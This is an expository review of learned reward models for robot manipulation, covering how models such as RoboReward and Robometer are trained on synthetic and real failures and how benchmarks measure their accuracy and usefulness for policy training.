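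The researchers then tested new wording in simulation by changing verbs and nouns in the instructions for six familiar tasks and asking nine volunteers to rephrase the instructions creatively. For example, "turn faucet left" became "spin nozzle left". One version of the model used a language network already trained on general text, while the other learned language only from the robot data.

| Instruction | With pretrained language network | Without |
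|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 40% |
| New verb | 51% | 33% |
| New noun | 51% | 39% |
| New verb and noun | 47% | 17% |
| Volunteers' wording | 46% | 21% |

Much of this robustness comes from general knowledge of language. A network trained on text about taps and nozzles can learn that the words can mean the same thing without any robot videos.

In the taxonomy's terms, rephrasing is a purely semantic change, because the robot still has to do the same thing. A new goal is harder, and Nair and colleagues did not report testing one. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, DVD used more varied data because LOReL was weak on new tasks. LOReL also can't judge some tasks, because it compares only two images. For example, it can't distinguish "close the drawer slowly" from "close the drawer quickly" when both begin and end with the same images.

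*Video-Language Critic* (2024), a later language-based reward, judges whole videos and learns from several kinds of robot. The paper reports that, with large-scale pretraining, the reward generalised to unseen tasks. A robot that learned with it needed about a third as much experience as one rewarded only for completing the task, or about half as much when the reward's training videos came entirely from other kinds of robot.

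## How general reward models are trained

A reward model that has to work in many homes needs training videos from many places, and robotics now has large collections of them. Open X-Embodiment, for example, combines about a million recordings of 22 kinds of robot. But these recordings are mostly demonstrations, so they show robots succeeding. When Lee and colleagues used part of this collection to train RoboReward, they gave every original episode the top score.

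A reward model can't learn to judge success from successful demonstrations alone. If every training video is scored 5 out of 5, a model can ignore the video, always answer 5 and make no errors. Labelling each frame with the fraction of time elapsed rules out a constant answer, but the model may still learn to track the robot's motion instead of the task. When a robot successfully opens a drawer, for example, its arm moves back as the drawer slides out, so the model can match the labels by following the arm. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Yuheng* that models trained on such labels predict steadily rising progress even when a robot stalls or drops an object.

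*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) explains the shortage of failure data by comparing robots with language models. Bad text is plentiful and easy to generate, while a robot's failures take up working time and can damage the robot or its surroundings. Developers who train policies by imitation also filter failures out of their datasets so that the policy doesn't copy them. Developers of reward models therefore either make failure examples from successes or collect real failures.

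### Turning successes into failures

A developer can turn a video of a successful task into a failure example by changing the instruction. If the video shows a robot opening the middle drawer, it should get the lowest score for "fold the towel", while for "open the top drawer" it shows a wrong-object failure. The drawer instruction is more useful for training because the model has to identify which drawer moved, whereas it can reject the towel instruction just by detecting that there is no towel.

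The developer can also cut the video short. If it stops after 5 seconds, when the drawer is only a few centimetres out, it shows an unfinished attempt and teaches the model that a good start isn't success. But the robot is still pulling normally at that point, so the shortened video doesn't show a jammed drawer or a slipping gripper.

Playing part of the video backwards teaches the model that a robot can lose progress. The edited video might play to the end and then rewind to the fifth second, so that the drawer opens and then slides most of the way shut. But like Robo-Dopamine's backward hops, a reversed success doesn't show setbacks such as a cup falling. Liang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models that real setbacks happen forwards in time.

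Simulators can produce more physically realistic failures, for example by disturbing the robot's movements. But a reward model may then learn to recognise the disturbance instead of the failure. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a policy could exploit such artefacts if the synthetic failures are physically implausible.

### RoboReward

Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward to score a finished rollout from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (complete success). They took at most 1,200 episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment because many datasets repeat the same scene and task. They also added all the rollouts from RoboArena, where people test policies on real robots and score each attempt from 0 to 100, and converted those scores to the five levels. RoboArena supplied real failures, but from only one type of robot.

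The researchers made further failures from the successful episodes in four steps.

1. A vision-language model describes the video in detail.
2. A language model proposes other instructions that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all.
3. A program cuts the original video at early, middle and late points and keeps the original instruction.
4. A vision-language model checks each new example against the definitions of the five levels. It discards examples whose instruction doesn't fit the scene or whose score is wrong.

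In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on a stove. With the instruction "clean the pot on the stove", the video gets a 1, for no success. With an instruction to put the pepper on the shelf, it counts as partial progress because the robot handled the pepper. A stricter judge could give that a 1 too, since the pepper may be no closer to the shelf, so some of the training labels are debatable.

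The resulting training set has 45,072 pairs of a rollout and a score. Lee and colleagues used another 6,232 pairs to choose the best version of the model and 2,831 to test it. No task description appears in more than one of the three sets, and a person checked every test example. They fine-tuned two sizes of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters, to predict the scores. The labelling steps are too slow to run while a robot practises, but the trained model can score a rollout in a single pass.

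To find out what the synthetic failures contributed, the researchers retrained the smaller model without some of them. The errors in the table are average distances from the correct level.

| Training data | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No synthetic failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

Training on rewards without synthetic failures raised the vision-language model's error on the whole benchmark from 1.032 to 1.450. The model had presumably learned to give a 5 to videos that look like part of Open X-Embodiment.

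The synthetic failures made almost no difference on RoboArena's real rollouts, which account for only about a twentieth of the overall average. The rest of the benchmark comes from Open X-Embodiment, where the failures are all shortened videos or changed instructions. The improvement in the overall average from 1.450 to 0.845 therefore shows that synthetic failures teach a model to recognise other synthetic failures. Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot aren't enough to train a general model. This is plausible, but the benchmark can't test it because it has no real failures from other robots.

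### Robometer

Robometer's training set is much larger. Liang and colleagues collected over a million robot and human trajectories, covering 21 robot embodiments. The set includes demonstrations, videos of people, simulations and many failed attempts. Most of the failures have no progress labels, so the researchers used those only in comparisons.

Each training example consists of an instruction and two videos, which the researchers pair in one of three ways:

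- **Different outcomes.** Both videos have the same instruction, but one shows more progress, such as a drawer opening fully in one and jamming in the other.
- **Different tasks.** One video matches the instruction and the other shows something else. The second video gets a progress label of 0 throughout.
- **Rewinding.** One video plays forwards and the other partly or wholly backwards, with progress labels that fall as the video rewinds.

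Robometer is built on the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL. The researchers reduce each of the two videos it compares to eight frames, so the model can't use their length to predict which is better. After each frame of the first video, they insert a marker that small additional networks use to estimate progress and the probability of success. Each marker can draw only on frames up to that point, so the trained model can score a robot while it is still working. They insert another marker after both videos to predict which is better.

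Training minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}}.$$

For the preference loss, let $q$ be the predicted probability that the first video is better. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \begin{cases} -\log q & \text{if the first video is better,} \\ -\log(1-q) & \text{if the second is better.} \end{cases}$$

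If the first video is better, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.61.

For progress, the model divides the range from 0 to 1 into ten bins and predicts a probability $\hat p_{t,i}$ for each bin $i$ at frame $t$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prog}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{10} c_{t,i}\,\log \hat p_{t,i},$$

where $c_{t,i}$ spreads the correct label over the two nearest bins. In a complete demonstration, the fifth of eight frames has a label of 0.625. If the nearest bins are centred on 0.55 and 0.65, they get weights of 0.25 and 0.75, whose average is 0.625. The finished model's progress score is the average of the bin centres, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Using bins lets the model represent a scene that could be either nearly finished or barely started, which a single number can't do.

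The success label $s_t$ is 0 for every frame of a demonstration except the last, where it is 1. With $\hat s_t$ as the predicted probability of success, the loss has the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{succ}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\big[s_t \log \hat s_t + (1-s_t)\log(1-\hat s_t)\big].$$

Seven of the eight frames are labeled 0, so a model could be right 87.5% of the time by never reporting success. The weights $w_t$ correct for this by making the rare successes count more.

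Liang and colleagues then tested what preferences and failures each added. They trained one set of models on simulated tasks and another on the large dataset, and tested the second set on videos from new scenes at three universities. In the table, "ranking" is Kendall's $\tau$, the share of rollout pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. "Gap" is the difference between the average final scores of successes and failures.

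| Training | Ranking, simulation | Gap, simulation | Ranking, new scenes | Gap, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With preferences | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failures | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

If there are no ties, the rankings in new scenes mean that the models ordered about 66%, 77% and 82% of pairs correctly. The models in the middle row were trained without failed attempts, so their comparisons came from successes with changed instructions or rewound videos. Liang and colleagues report that adding failures produced the largest gains, which is true in simulation but not in the new scenes, where the comparisons between edited successes helped more. In simulation, adding failures also more than doubled the training videos, from 1,709 to 3,638, so some of that gain may have come from having more data.

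All three versions were about equally good at giving higher scores to later frames of successful videos, so a test that used only successes would not have shown most of the improvement.

The pretrained vision-language model that Robometer is built on matters even more. When the researchers replaced it with a smaller network without that pretraining, the ranking score in new scenes fell to 0.01, no better than guessing. A general reward model therefore seems to need general knowledge of images and language, although the network's smaller size may explain part of the drop.

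### Asking an untrained model

Some developers skip the training and ask a general vision-language model for a score. One such method, GVL, gives the model the frames of a video in shuffled order and asks how complete the task is in each. If the frames were in order, the model could give plausible answers just by counting upwards. When the task is to open a drawer, the shuffled frames might show the drawer open, then shut, then half open, so the model has to look at the drawer to answer 100%, 0% and 50%.

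Another method, TOPReward, prompts the model to judge whether the video shows the task being completed. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the answer "true". If this probability is 0.02 when the gripper reaches the handle and 0.60 when the drawer is open, the reward rises from −3.9 to −0.5.

These methods need no robot data and can improve whenever a better general model comes out. But Zhang and colleagues note that the scores are not calibrated measures of progress, so developers often have to rescale them or choose a threshold. Tian and colleagues add that general models are poor at judging safety failures by robots because their training data included few examples.

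### Adapting to a task from one demonstration

An instruction such as "open the middle drawer" specifies the goal but not how much of the task is done once the gripper touches the handle. A demonstration can provide that measure of progress. Tan and colleagues trained Robo-Dopamine on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. Each sample is a pair of moments, so one video can provide many samples.

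For a new task, the developers fine-tune the model on a single expert demonstration. The model also needs a picture of the goal as input. Someone therefore has to do each new task once before the robot can judge it. The 2026 conference version of the paper, *General Process Reward Modeling for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, reports that a robot that practised with the adapted model reached 95% success in about an hour.

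The model described in *Yuheng* uses a demonstration without any retraining. The user picks $K$ keyframes from it and gives each a progress value $p_i$. For a new camera image, the model predicts the probability $\pi_i$ that the scene matches each keyframe and computes

$$\hat p = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \pi_i\, p_i.$$

Suppose the keyframes show the gripper away from the drawer (0), the gripper on the handle (0.3), the drawer half open (0.6) and the drawer fully open (1). Probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 for these keyframes give a progress score of 0.65. A user who thinks reaching the handle should count for more can change 0.3 to 0.5.

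Liu and colleagues trained this model on only 16,321 trajectories, but these included failures and had progress labels based on what happened in the scene. General vision-language models wrote a scoring guide for each task and then labelled the videos. When they trained the same architecture on labels based on elapsed time instead, its average error per frame was about twice as large. This suggests that good labels can make up for a much smaller dataset.

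However, the model scores each image separately, without information about how the current rollout began, so it can't judge some tasks that depend on the starting scene, such as moving two cups further apart.

### Using the clock to label single frames

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, relied on time order alone. They took videos from 24 sources, including real robots, people and simulations, and sampled 11 frames from each, with progress labels of 0, 0.1 and so on up to 1. From the same eight-billion-parameter vision-language model, they then trained three separate reward models:

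- A comparison model judges which of two frames is closer to the goal and gives a reward of 1 or −1.
- A progress model assigns a frame one of the 11 progress levels.
- A completion model says whether the task is done.

All three can also take the rollout's first frame as input, which helps with tasks that depend on the starting scene. They can provide a reward while the robot is still working, but their training labels include no failures. For example, the comparison model learns from pairs of frames in which the later frame is always closer to the goal.

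Training reduced the progress model's average error from 0.378 to 0.302, measured against the same kind of time labels it was trained on. If the test frames were spread evenly over the 11 levels, always answering 0.5 would have given a lower error, 0.273. A constant answer would be useless as a reward because it can't distinguish better from worse, but the comparison shows that the trained model's scores were far from accurate even against those labels.

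### Labelling what went wrong

Models trained in late 2026 use more detailed labels for real failures. If a robot drops a cup on its way to a shelf, nobody can say exactly how far along the task is, but it is clearly less far along than just before the drop. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons for training in *Event2Reward*. From about 100,000 recordings of real robots, they selected and labelled events in which progress stalled, fell or recovered. A vision-language model and a person labelled each recording independently, and other people reviewed the disagreements.

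When a robot drops an object and recovers it, the progress score between the two events should be lower than both the score before the drop, $\bar p_a$, and the score after the recovery, $\bar p_r$. The loss for a frame in between is

$$\ell(t) = \big[\max\big(0,\; p_t - \min(\bar p_a, \bar p_r) + m\big)\big]^2,$$

where $m$ is the required margin. Suppose the score is 0.60 before the drop and 0.70 after the recovery, and the margin is 0.10. A score of 0.65 while the cup is on the table gives a loss of 0.0225, and any score of 0.50 or less gives no loss. The model therefore learns that the score must fall, but not by exactly how much.

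Successful recordings without such events still get elapsed-time labels, and the researchers found that the model needed both these labels and the relations. After further training on relations alone, it satisfied 59% of the relations in held-out rollouts, more than any other version, but its scores barely changed during a rollout, with an average range of 0.002. With time labels alone, it satisfied 42%. With both, the average range was 0.51 and the model satisfied 54% of the relations, so it still failed to show the required drop in progress in nearly half the cases.

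Nie and colleagues also compared relations with preferences between whole rollouts, using the same additional recordings. On four simulated tasks, adding relations to the time labels raised average success over policy training from 19.6% to 36.7%, while adding preferences left it at 19.4%. This is consistent with the Robometer results, which showed that preferences help a model rank whole rollouts. A preference for one rollout over another doesn't show when the worse one went wrong, and training a policy with a reward at every step requires that information.

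Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFailAtlas*, go further and label the type of failure. They recorded 124,354 simulated rollouts of the policy π0.5, of which 85,969 were failures, and added detailed labels to 29,500 rollouts. The labels cover 36 types of failure, 15 kinds of unmet requirement, and whether the robot recovered. Progress depends on which steps are complete and still valid:

$$\text{progress} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{c_1}{n_1} + \frac{c_2}{n_2} + \dots + \frac{c_m}{n_m}\right),$$

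where $m$ is the number of phases in the task, $n_j$ the number of steps in phase $j$, and $c_j$ the number of those steps that hold at the moment. Suppose opening a drawer has two phases: reaching and gripping the handle, then pulling the drawer halfway and all the way out. With the handle gripped and the drawer half open, progress is $\tfrac12(1 + \tfrac12) = 0.75$. If the gripper slips off but stays near the handle, the grip no longer counts and progress falls to 0.50.

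Zhao and colleagues trained one model to predict only progress and success and another to predict the failure labels too. The extra labels did not make the progress scores more accurate, with an average error of 0.0956 with them and 0.0857 without. But policies trained with predicted failures as penalties succeeded about 51% of the time, compared with 40% for policies rewarded only for progress and success. The test rollouts came from the same simulated tasks as the training rollouts, so the low errors may not carry over to new tasks or real cameras.

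### How much real failures matter

Tian and colleagues argue that researchers should deliberately collect and share recordings of robots failing, working badly and behaving dangerously. They tested three kinds of reward model against people's rankings of real rollouts from RoboArena: ReWiND, which is trained with rewound videos; GVL, which involves no reward training; and Robo-Dopamine. When the task was to pick and place objects, the models' rankings matched people's for 72% to 77% of pairs of rollouts. When the task required a tool, they matched for only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

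In another example, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without touching a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models kept raising their scores. Each had been designed or trained to recognise progress, and the lid was getting closer to the table.

Missing failure data is only one possible explanation for these results. Tool use also involves smaller and less visible details than picking up an object, and Tian and colleagues ranked rollouts by adding up the rewards for every frame, which can favour slower attempts if the rollouts differ in length.

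More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers kept GVL's underlying vision-language model unchanged and gave it examples of failure before asking for a score. Videos of real failures brought its rankings closer to people's than written descriptions did, and reduced serious false positives. But the examples showed common failures of the task being judged, so the experiment doesn't show that failures on some tasks help a model judge others.

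Reward models seem to learn different things from synthetic and real failures. Changing the instruction can turn any successful video into an attempt at the wrong task, which is an easy way to train a model to pay attention to the instruction. Robots also fail this way, but recordings of real failures are unlikely to cover every wrong object in every scene. But no edit to a successful video will show nuts spilling off a plate or a lid hitting a bowl. Simulation may be the only option for failures too dangerous to record, such as spilling boiling water.

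Real failures also depend on the policy that produced them. The failures in *RoboFailAtlas* all come from π0.5, and a more capable policy may make mistakes that π0.5 never got far enough into a task to make. Developers will therefore have to keep collecting new failures as policies improve.

Deployed robots could supply failures for training. If a thousand home robots performed 200,000 rollouts a day and 4% failed, they would produce 8,000 failures a day, enough to match the number in *RoboFailAtlas* in 11 days. To find these failures, people could check the rollouts that a reward model flags as likely failures. But the model would tend to misclassify some failures as successes, and those are the most useful ones for training it. People would therefore also have to check a random sample of the rollouts that the model classified as successes.

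## How accurate present reward models are

A reward model can do well on one measure of accuracy and badly on another. Researchers may check how far its scores are from the correct ones, whether its scores rise during a successful rollout, or whether it ranks better rollouts above worse ones.

### Three measures of accuracy

Mean absolute error is the average distance between a model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$ over $N$ rollouts:

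$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lvert \hat r_i - r_i \rvert.$$

On RoboReward's scale from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (complete success), the largest possible error is 4. If all five levels were equally common, a program that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. The same average can come from many small errors or a few large ones. A model with an average error of 0.4 might be one level off on four rollouts in ten, or it might score nine correctly and give a 5 to the tenth, in which the drawer never moved and the correct score was 1.

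Value-order correlation measures how closely progress scores follow time during a successful rollout. It is 1 if the scores rise steadily and 0 if they are unrelated to time. Researchers use successful rollouts because progress mostly increases with time in them. However, a program that ignored the video and output the elapsed time would also have a correlation of 1, even though it would report steady progress while a robot pulled on a jammed drawer.

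Rank agreement compares the final scores of failed, partly successful and successful rollouts of the same task. The usual measure is Kendall's $\tau_a$, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly, with ties counted as neither. Random scores give about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure ignores the size of the scores, so 0.90 for a failure, 0.91 for a partial success and 0.92 for a success count as a perfect ranking, even though a robot that treats any score above 0.5 as a success would accept all three.

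The table shows how three imperfect models might score three attempts to open a drawer. The correct scores are 2 for a drawer that jams after two centimetres, 3 for one left half open and 5 for one fully open.

| Model | Jammed | Half open | Fully open | Average error | $\tau_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives full marks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Always one level too low | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1 |
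| Counts half open as open | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The model with the lowest error gives a half-open drawer the top score. The model that always scores one level too low ranks the attempts perfectly, but a robot that requires a 5 to register success would never register one.

### RoboRewardBench

In January 2026, Lee and colleagues published RoboRewardBench, the human-checked test set that accompanies RoboReward. It has 2,831 rollouts from 14 types of robot, and they used it to test 22 vision-language models. The overall error is an average over 23 datasets, each with equal weight. The table shows selected results, with a separate column for the error on RoboArena, the dataset of real policy rollouts that people scored.

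| Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, without reward training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B (last place) | 1.607 | 1.443 |

The general-purpose models all date from 2025, so these results are for an older generation of models. Even the best model was off by two-thirds of a level on average.

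RoboArena is probably the better indication of how accurate a reward model would be on a working robot, because its failures are real. Training on rewards reduced the eight-billion-parameter model's error from 0.892 to 0.665 overall, but only from 0.847 to 0.768 on RoboArena.

The way Lee and colleagues made the labels may also have favoured some models. GPT-5 mini helped design the changed instructions and checked the resulting scores, and the people who verified the test set could read its explanations. This could have helped GPT-5 mini itself, which beat the larger GPT-5, and RoboReward, which learned from labels made in the same way. It probably doesn't fully explain GPT-5 mini's lead over GPT-5, because GPT-5 mini also beat GPT-5 on RoboArena, where people originally gave the scores.

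A single model's accuracy varied greatly between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.394 on a set in which two arms reach for and unfold a towel. On a third set, which includes laying a table and making coffee, its error was 1.200. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 0.167 on that third set, and Qwen3-VL 8B, the base model for RoboReward, had 0.700, so reward training made the model worse on those tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranged from 0.283 to 1.789 across datasets. Some of these datasets have only 60 or 70 test rollouts, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The overall error is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will judge a particular robot in a particular setting.

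### Ranking rollouts in new scenes

In March 2026, Liang and colleagues reported tests of their model, Robometer, on videos of 976 rollouts that none of the compared models had seen. The videos were recorded at three universities and show six embodiments, counting human hands as one. Three of the six were missing from Robometer's training data.

| Model | Correlation with time | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|
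| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| ReWiND | 0.51 | 0.01 |

ReWiND's scores correlated moderately with time but ranked rollouts no better than chance. The larger of the two RoboReward versions had a much lower error on RoboRewardBench than the smaller one, but it ranked these rollouts slightly less accurately.

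Two of the comparisons are uneven. RoboReward gives only five different scores, so it produces more ties, which earn no credit in $\tau_a$. Robo-Dopamine was tested without the goal image and demonstration it is designed to use.

Choosing a reward model only by how well its scores correlate with time can select one whose scores barely separate success from failure. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL on RoboFAC, a dataset of about 11,000 simulated and real rollouts that includes many failures. The resulting model's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with time, higher than the 0.65 of a Robometer without this extra training. But its rank agreement was only 0.10, against Robometer's 0.44, and its final scores were on average just 0.008 higher for successes than for failures.

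Robometer's rank agreement was also lower on RoboFAC (0.44) than in the university scenes (0.64). Fine-tuning on RoboFAC raised the 0.44 to 0.80, so a developer can expect much better judgements after fine-tuning on labelled rollouts from the robot's own tasks.

### Newer models and harder tests

Two newer benchmarks provide the best evidence on models from late 2026. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models and general-purpose models on 2,792 rollouts of 35 two-armed tasks, 20 of them on real robots. The table gives results for models that received no demonstration of the task.

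| Model | Success scored above failure | Correlation with time | Forwards, then backwards | Correct instruction preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 47% |
| Flora | 90% | 0.94 | 0.83 | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 89% | 0.93 | 0.89 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88% | 0.84 | 0.81 | 53% |
| Robometer | 81% | 0.86 | 0.89 | 29% |
| TOPReward 32B | 60% | 0.94 | 0.25 | 26% |
| RoboReward 8B | 31% | 0.83 | 0.43 | 13% |

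The "success scored above failure" column is the share of pairs in which the successful rollout got the higher final score. By this measure, the newest general-purpose models are now ahead of Robometer and level with Flora, a specialised reward model. Ties count as errors, and RoboReward's five-level scale produces many of them, so its 31% does not mean that it is worse than guessing.

For the "forwards, then backwards" column, the researchers played each successful rollout to the end and then in reverse, measured how well the scores matched the true direction in each half, and averaged the two results. A program that reported only elapsed time would get 1 for the forward half and −1 for the reversed half, averaging 0. On ordinary successes, TOPReward's scores follow time as closely as Flora's do, but they largely fail to reflect the reversal.

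In the last column, a model had to score the instruction the robot had carried out above all four altered versions, which changed the object, the action, the placement or some other condition. Random scores would pass 20% of the time. Most of the general-purpose models did worst when the object was changed. GPT-6.1 Sol scored the correct instruction above one with a different action 94% of the time, but above one with a different object only 61% of the time. A robot that opens the top drawer instead of the middle one may therefore still receive much of the reward.

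Liu and colleagues also tested failed recoveries, such as when a robot drops a cup, tries to pick it up and fails. They expect a model's score to fall with the drop, rise during the attempt and fall again when the attempt fails. A score that moved up or down at random in each stage would match this pattern 12.5% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol matched it 32% of the time, and the highest rate was 38%, from a newer Robo-Dopamine model that had seen one demonstration. The expected pattern is debatable, though, because a model that predicted the failure and lowered its score during the attempt would count as wrong.

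People steered the robots by remote control in every RoboValue rollout, including the failures, so those failures may look different from a policy's own mistakes. A November 2026 survey by Liang and colleagues, a different team from Robometer's, includes a benchmark that uses only rollouts of learned policies on real robots. It covers 27 evaluators, and their results on judging whole rollouts differ sharply from their results on following rollouts moment by moment.

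The best evaluators were good at judging whole rollouts. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora each gave the highest final score to the most complete attempt at the task at least three-quarters of the time, while a random choice would be right less than half the time. The tenth of rollouts with the highest final scores from Robometer or RoboReward contained about twice the usual share of full successes.

No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. When GPT-6.1 Sol received the images in order, it detected 24% of the drops in progress, and 74% of the drops it reported were real. When it compared images in pairs, it detected 36%, but only 33% of the drops it reported were real. Robometer detected 26%, and 18% of the drops it reported were real. RoboReward 4B detected 4%. In the example where a robot knocks over a bookshelf, only five of the nine evaluators shown lowered their scores.

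Overall accuracy hides this weakness. The most accurate evaluator was right 87% of the time, but the published figures imply that about 90% of the changes in the test were rises. A program that always answered "rising" would therefore have been more accurate than any of the evaluators.

Wrong placements were especially hard for the general-purpose models. A dropped cup looks like a setback whatever the instruction, but a cup placed on the wrong shelf looks like progress unless the model checks where it was supposed to go. The general-purpose models reported setbacks much more often than usual when an object was dropped, but only slightly more often when it was put in the wrong place. Robometer did better on wrong placements but still caught at most half of them.

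### Robots that learned from these scores

A reward model can make many mistakes and still be useful for training. Lee and colleagues tested this with a small arm and two tasks, placing a toy monkey on a towel and opening a drawer, in settings not in RoboReward's training data. Starting from a policy trained on demonstrations, the robot practised each task for 6,000 steps (at least 86 attempts) with each source of reward. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

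| Source of reward | Toy onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward produced most of the improvement that a person's verdicts did, without anyone having to watch. The size of the gap between the two is uncertain because each policy had only 20 trials. On the toy task, the policy trained with human reward succeeded 15 times (75%) and the one trained with RoboReward succeeded 10 times (50%). If the two policies were equally good, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 19% of the time. RoboReward's improvement over the starting policy is much clearer, with successes rising from 1 to 10 on the toy task and from 2 to 16 on the drawer.

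Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 wrongly gave full marks to a rollout in which the gripper fell to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and only 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also wrongly gave full marks when the robot was still holding the monkey above the towel.

To find out why, they asked the model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly, down to the label on a can of green beans, but got the key events wrong. For the shut drawer, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box. For the opened drawer, its description stopped when the gripper was about to grasp the handle. For the monkey, it described a placement that the video did not clearly show. The model seems to have filled in what usually happens when a robot reaches for a handle or carries a toy to a towel. Lee and colleagues report that RoboReward also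 gives some false rewards, which help explain the gap between it and human reward.

The Robometer paper reports a similar experiment on a larger arm, again with 20 trials per policy. With Robometer's scores, the success rate on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, compared with 55% for RoboReward 4B. On a two-stage task, the rate rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward. The reward model also determined when each attempt ended, so a person only had to reset the scene.

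RoboReward often gave full marks for an unrelated action, such as picking up the wrong object. This rewarded the mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could take the right action. However, the comparison used the smaller RoboReward model, and on the single-stage task a gap as large as the one between 85% and 55% would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

Reward models can also do the less demanding job of selecting training data. In *HELP*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two people supervise 12 robots. One person reset scenes and called for help, and the other took control remotely. The VLAC-CUT model divided the robots' own rollouts into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and the system kept the useful ones for training. The policies reached success rates of 80% to 95% on four real tasks. With the same amount of human correction, training on both the corrections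 and the selected stretches raised success rates 1.5 to 3 times as much as training on the corrections alone.

VLAC-CUT is far from accurate. In the survey's tests, a version of it detected only 27% of the moments when progress fell. At least half the failures involving a missing effect or a broken constraint also received a final score as high as a typical success. It could still help in *HELP*, probably because people were also supplying corrections. Discarding a good stretch of video also matters little when 12 robots are constantly recording more.

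### How well accuracy predicts learning

Lee and colleagues tested whether more accurate reward models produce more successful policies. They saved their five-level reward model at several points during its training and measured each version's error on held-out rollouts from three simulated Robomimic tasks. They then used each version to train policies on those tasks until the policies stopped improving. The correlation between a version's accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83.

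This is good evidence that a more accurate reward helps when accuracy is measured on the task the robot will learn. It is weaker evidence about how to choose between finished reward models, because all the versions came from the same base model and one was that model before any reward training. Including a very poor reward model tends to raise the correlation, even if accuracy is a poor guide to which of the better ones will work best.

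A smaller experiment with Robometer supports the same conclusion and suggests that the choice of measure matters. Liang and colleagues trained policies on two simulated tasks with three versions of the model, repeating each run five times. Policies learned faster with the version whose rank agreement was 0.92 than with those at 0.74 and 0.63. The versions' correlations with time were 0.98, 0.90 and 0.96 respectively, so that measure separated them much less clearly.

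There is little evidence of how accurate reward models are on new tasks with real robots. Lee and colleagues point out that RoboReward 8B had a lower benchmark error than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and also trained better policies, but with only two models, the rankings could match by chance. RoboReward 8B's error also ranged from 0.100 to 1.394 between datasets, so its average of 0.665 is a poor guide to its error on any particular new task.

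A developer would learn more by labelling some rollouts of the task itself. If individual errors have a standard deviation of about one level, 50 labelled rollouts are enough to estimate the average error to within about 0.3. That would distinguish a model with an average error of 0.1 from one with an average error of 1.4, but not a model at 0.67 from one at 0.85.

A policy's improvement doesn't prove that its reward was accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that improvement also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy is built and how people reset the scene. A policy that already succeeds fairly often may improve with a crude reward, while one that never reaches the object may learn nothing from a reward that accurately marks success or failure at the end of each attempt.

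Reward models have been tested least on long tasks. RoboReward's training and test data consist mainly of short tasks, and Lee and colleagues leave longer ones to future work. RoboValue includes rollouts in which similar scenes recur at different stages. On these, the correlation between progress scores and time was 0.90 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.52 for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.02 for Robometer. A high correlation doesn't prove that a model remembers what the robot has done, since TOPReward 32B reached 0.91 but largely missed reversals. GPT-6.1 Sol did well on both recurring scenes and reversals.

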